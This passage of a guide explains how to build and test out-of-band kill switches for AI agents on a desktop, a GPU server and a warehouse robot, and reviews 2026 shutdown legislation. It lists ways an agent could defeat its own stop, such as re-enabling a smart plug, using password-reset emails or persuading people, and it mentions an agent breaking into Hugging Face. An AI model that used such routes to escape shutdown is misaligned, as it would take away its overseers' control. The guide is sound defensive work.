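The relay should be self-holding, with one of its own contacts supplying its coil. Once it opens, it stays open until someone presses a reset button beside it. It also stays open after a blackout, regardless of the desktop's firmware settings.

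The monitor runs on the stop controller and counts deletions through its own read-only login to the mail provider, so software on the desktop can't falsify the count.

As a second stop, the owner can revoke the key that the agent uses to call its model. The owner does this on the model provider's website, so it works even if the relay has stuck. It also stops any copy of the agent that uses the same key, but not a script that is already running. If the home internet connection fails, the owner can't reach the relay by phone, but the agent can't reach its model or the mailbox either, so the main risk is to the files on the desktop.

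### The GPU server

A server that runs its own model has no provider key to revoke, and disconnecting it from the network doesn't stop the agent, so the stop has to cut the power.

A stop computer on the management network sends the BMC a forced power-off command and turns off the switch port that carries the server's ordinary traffic. It then watches the current on both power cords and cuts power at both outlets if the current has not fallen to the standby level within 10 seconds. The standby level is the BMC's own draw, which the owner has to measure beforehand.

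Starting with the BMC keeps its event log available for the investigation. But an owner who suspects an intruder should cut power at both outlets at once, since a compromised BMC could ignore the command.

People are slower to stop a server that is also running other people's work. The best remedy is to give the agent its own server. If that isn't possible, the other programs on the server can save their progress every 30 minutes, so that a power cut loses at most half an hour's work.

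### The warehouse robot

Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and a language model on its onboard computer chooses where it goes. The handheld remote sends keep-alives several times a second, and the safety controller starts braking if none arrives for 0.5 seconds. The robot covers 0.75 metres in that time. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes another second and another 0.75 metres, so the robot stops 1.5 metres from where it was when the last keep-alive arrived.

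The obstacle scanner has to act sooner. If it reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 0.9 metres to stop, so the scanner must detect a person from farther away than that.

Stopping the wheels leaves the agent running, and it could still call a lift or direct other robots. Once the wheel sensors show that the robot has stopped, the safety controller should open another relay to cut power to the agent's computer. The brakes grip without power, so the robot stays put even on a ramp.

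### Checking what the agent can reach

None of these designs protects against a compromised host if the agent can reach the parts that make up the stop. To check, the owner writes down every part of the stop, including the phone, the accounts and the router, and compares it with a list of everything the agent can reach:

- passwords, keys and logged-in sessions on the host, including those saved in the browser
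- every device that responds on the host's network
- anything plugged into the host, such as a battery backup's USB cable
- accounts that can reset the passwords of other accounts, especially email
- people who act on the agent's messages

Any part that appears on both lists fails the check.

Suppose an owner uses a smart plug instead of the relay. The agent has the password to the plug's home-automation account because the owner once asked it to dim the lights in the evening. The agent could turn the plug back on, or remove it from the app before anyone needs it, so the plug fails as an out-of-band kill switch.

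The owner moves the plug to a new account registered to their usual email address. The agent sorts that inbox, so it could open a password-reset link for the account, and the plug fails the check again. The table shows the rest.

| Part of the stop | How the agent could reach it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Smart plug | Home-automation password | Move the plug to its own account |
| The plug's own account | Reset link sent to the inbox the agent sorts | Register it with an address the agent can't open |
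| Login codes sent by text | The desktop displays the phone's messages | Turn that feature off, or use a code app on the phone |
| Router | Password saved in the desktop's browser | Change the password and keep it off the desktop |
| Switch on the wall outlet | It can't, unless it persuades a person | Tell the household who may turn the machine back on |

A written list can be wrong, so the owner should also log in to the host with the agent's account and try to open each control page, then repeat this as an administrator. The second attempt shows which pages an intruder with full rights could open. Each new add-on, device or saved password extends the agent's reach, so the owner has to repeat the check each time.

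The owner should also note which power supply, network and company each part depends on, because the list of what the agent can reach does not show common-cause failures. For example, the phone command and the monitor would both fail if the home router did.

### A time budget

The harm an agent does before it stops depends on five delays. Detection is the time until someone or something notices the problem, and decision is the time spent choosing to act. Signalling carries the order to the actuator, actuation stops the machine, and residual activity is whatever continues afterwards, such as deletions that the mail provider has already received. If the agent acts at a steady rate r:

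harm = r × (detection + decision + signalling + actuation + residual activity)

Suppose the desktop agent starts deleting 5 messages a second. On average, an owner at home who looks at the screen every two minutes notices after one minute, and an owner who is away and checks the phone every half hour notices after 15 minutes. The automatic trigger checks the mailbox every 10 seconds and acts if it finds at least 50 deletions in the past minute. The agent reaches that limit in 10 seconds, and the next check comes within another 10 seconds.

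| | Person at home | Person away | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 s | 900 s | Up to 20 s |
| Decision | 10 s | 30 s | 0 s |
| Signalling | 15 s | 20 s | 1 s |
| Actuation | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Residual activity | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 87.1 s | 952.1 s | Up to 23.1 s |
| Messages deleted | About 435 | About 4,760 | Up to about 115 |

Detection takes most of the time in every column, so a faster relay would make almost no difference. Even a power button that takes 5.3 seconds to act would add only 6% to the total for the person at home.

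An alert is the simplest improvement for an owner who is away. If the monitor sends a message to the owner's phone after 20 seconds and the owner notices it 30 seconds later, the total falls to about 102 seconds and the loss to about 510 messages. An alert doesn't help if the owner is asleep. An agent left alone for eight hours at this rate could delete 144,000 messages, which is more than many mailboxes hold.

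Faster agents need more frequent checks. The coding agent from earlier sections deleted 480 files a second. If those files were on a network drive whose log the monitor could read, a check every 10 seconds would allow up to about 5,400 deletions before the stop. Checking every second would reduce that to about 1,050.

The formula fails when one command does all the damage. An agent that moves 10,000 messages to the trash with a single request has finished before any monitor can count them. Only a limit set beforehand can help, such as a mail login that lets the agent label messages but not delete them. Many mail services keep deleted messages for some weeks, so the owner should put the tightest limits on irreversible actions, such as emptying the trash or sending a payment.

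### False trips and missed ones

An automatic trigger will sometimes stop an agent that is doing what its owner wanted, such as clearing out old newsletters. Suppose this happens twice a month and wastes 20 minutes each time, or 8 hours a year. If a real runaway would take 30 hours to repair without the trigger and 1 hour with it, the trigger saves 29 hours per runaway. It is then worth having if runaways happen more often than about once every three and a half years.

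Few owners know how often their agent will run away, but the calculation shows which numbers matter. If runaways are rarer, the owner can raise the limit or make a false trip less disruptive. A two-stage trigger makes false trips less disruptive. At 50 deletions a minute it alerts the owner and disconnects the desktop, which is easy to undo, and at 200 it cuts the power.

Too many false trips also lead people to switch the trigger off, which the calculation doesn't account for. For the robot, though, a false stop wastes a few seconds and a missed one could injure somebody, so its scanner should be sensitive even if the false stops are annoying.

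A stop works best when a person and an automatic trigger can each halt the agent alone. Suppose the trigger misses one harmful episode in five and the person misses one in ten. If they fail independently, both would miss one in 50. The true rate is probably higher, because damage that a deletion counter misses, such as a subtly wrong edit to a spreadsheet, is often hard for a person to notice too.

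### Testing the real actuator

A proof test has to cut the power or stop the wheels, because a test that ends with a message on the phone shows only that the phone works. This is a reasonable schedule for the desktop:

| When | Test | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Every evening | Shut the desktop down normally, then open the relay | The meter reads zero |
| Every month | Have the agent rename files in a test folder on a network drive, then stop it from the phone using mobile data | The last change comes within 5 seconds of the command, and the desktop is still off 10 minutes later |
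| Every three months | Exceed the deletion limit in a test mailbox | The relay opens without help within 25 seconds |
| Every three months | Crash the stop controller on purpose | The relay opens within about 10 seconds |
| Every year | Switch the room's power off and on while the stop is in force | The desktop stays off |
| Every year, and after any change to the agent or the stop | Repeat the check of what the agent can reach | No part of the stop is on the agent's list |

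The evening test adds no work, because the owner is turning the desktop off anyway. It also reveals a welded relay within a day instead of a year, which reduces the average chance of an undetected weld by a factor of 365. But it does not test the phone command or the monitor, so the longer tests are still necessary.

The monthly test cuts the power while the desktop is running, so the owner should save everything and make a backup first. The network drive records the time of each change, so the result does not depend on the desktop's own clock or logs.

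On the GPU server, staff should test the BMC and the outlets separately, since a successful stop by one would hide a fault in the other. Switching off one outlet at a time also shows whether the labels are right, because the current on that cord should drop to zero while the other cord takes the load. Staff then have to switch off both outlets together, ideally during planned maintenance.

The robot needs a separate stopping test for each button, with the heaviest load it carries and on the steepest ramp it uses. Someone marks the floor where the stop begins and measures how far the robot travels before it halts. If it takes 2 metres instead of 1.5, its brakes may be worn or its load too heavy, and it should not work near people until someone finds out why.

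If any test fails, the agent should stay off until someone has repaired the stop and repeated the test. An owner who keeps using the agent in the meantime should at least stay in the room with it.

### Who may stop the agent and who may restart it

Anyone who sees the agent doing harm should be able to stop it without asking permission. At home, this includes every adult, and they should all know where the button is. In a company, it means whoever is on call, including at night. The company should promise not to punish anyone for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Requiring a manager's approval would add minutes to the time budget and prevent the stop altogether if the manager didn't answer.

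Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. Before restarting it, a person has to know why it stopped, revoke its tokens, and deal with any jobs it left running elsewhere. For the GPU server, one person can investigate and another, who is not waiting for the agent's output, can approve the restart.

Software, including a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, may also trigger a stop, but no software should be able to restore the machine. A self-holding relay enforces this physically, because a program can open it but a person has to reset it by hand. The drawback is that an owner who is travelling can't restart the desktop after a false trip.

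Giving many people and programs the power to stop a machine also makes it easier for someone to stop it maliciously. For a desktop, that is only a nuisance. If a sudden stop could cause harm, the owner should allow remote triggers only to bring the machine to its safe state, and reserve the immediate power cut for people at the machine.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers considering AI shutdown in 2026 have concentrated on large companies. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would require certain companies to keep the ability to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident. The company would have to confirm that it had obeyed, but, as in cluster fencing, the department wouldn't rely on the target's own report and would have to verify compliance by an audit,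 an inspection or similar means.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in January, when it would otherwise lapse.

The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. No home user or small business comes close to these thresholds. A draft dated 13 July also exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. The exemption adds little at these thresholds, but the department would revise the definitions every year. If the thresholds fell, the exemption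 would still protect home users, but not small businesses that use an agent commercially.

The bill may also miss some serious incidents at large companies. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers incidents outside such tests and applies to systems that companies offer to others.

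California has proposed kill switches for AI but has not required them. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September revived a kill-switch idea he had vetoed in 2024. The order led to an expert report, whose recommendations came out on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

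The state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut them down, which is sensible for the same reason that a proof test is. The recommendations need legislation, and legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

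Members of both houses of the UK Parliament proposed an emergency power to switch off AI models, but the government rejected it in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's argument that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". The proposal can still proceed through Parliament but is unlikely to become law without government support. The Cabinet Office's argument is reasonable for a national ban, but it doesn't apply to a single machine, because the owner can stop that machine whatever happens abroad.

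The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in October that the government was planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It was also considering changes to a cybersecurity bill for essential services, such as the reporting of near misses. A broader law looks unlikely for now. Constantin reported on 7 December that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had warned that a UK AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (*Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'*, 2026).

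Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, contains the most direct requirement for a stop. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can use a stop button or similar procedure to bring them "to a halt in a safe state". The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

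Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require the stop to be out-of-band, so a button in the agent's own software might satisfy it. An agent that sorts its owner's mail is not high-risk, and the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. But if a small firm set up a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, the Act could treat the firm as the provider of a high-risk system, and the firm would have to supply the stop itself.

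In all four places, the owner of a private desktop therefore still chooses the button, relay and tests. The US bill could still affect that desktop through the company that runs its model. A shutdown order would cut the agent off in the middle of a task, and the company would have to warn users only "to the extent practicable". The agent's scripts should therefore be able to stop halfway safely, and a robot that depends on a remote model should enter its safe state when the model stops responding. Such an order would not stop the GPU server, because its owner already has the weights.
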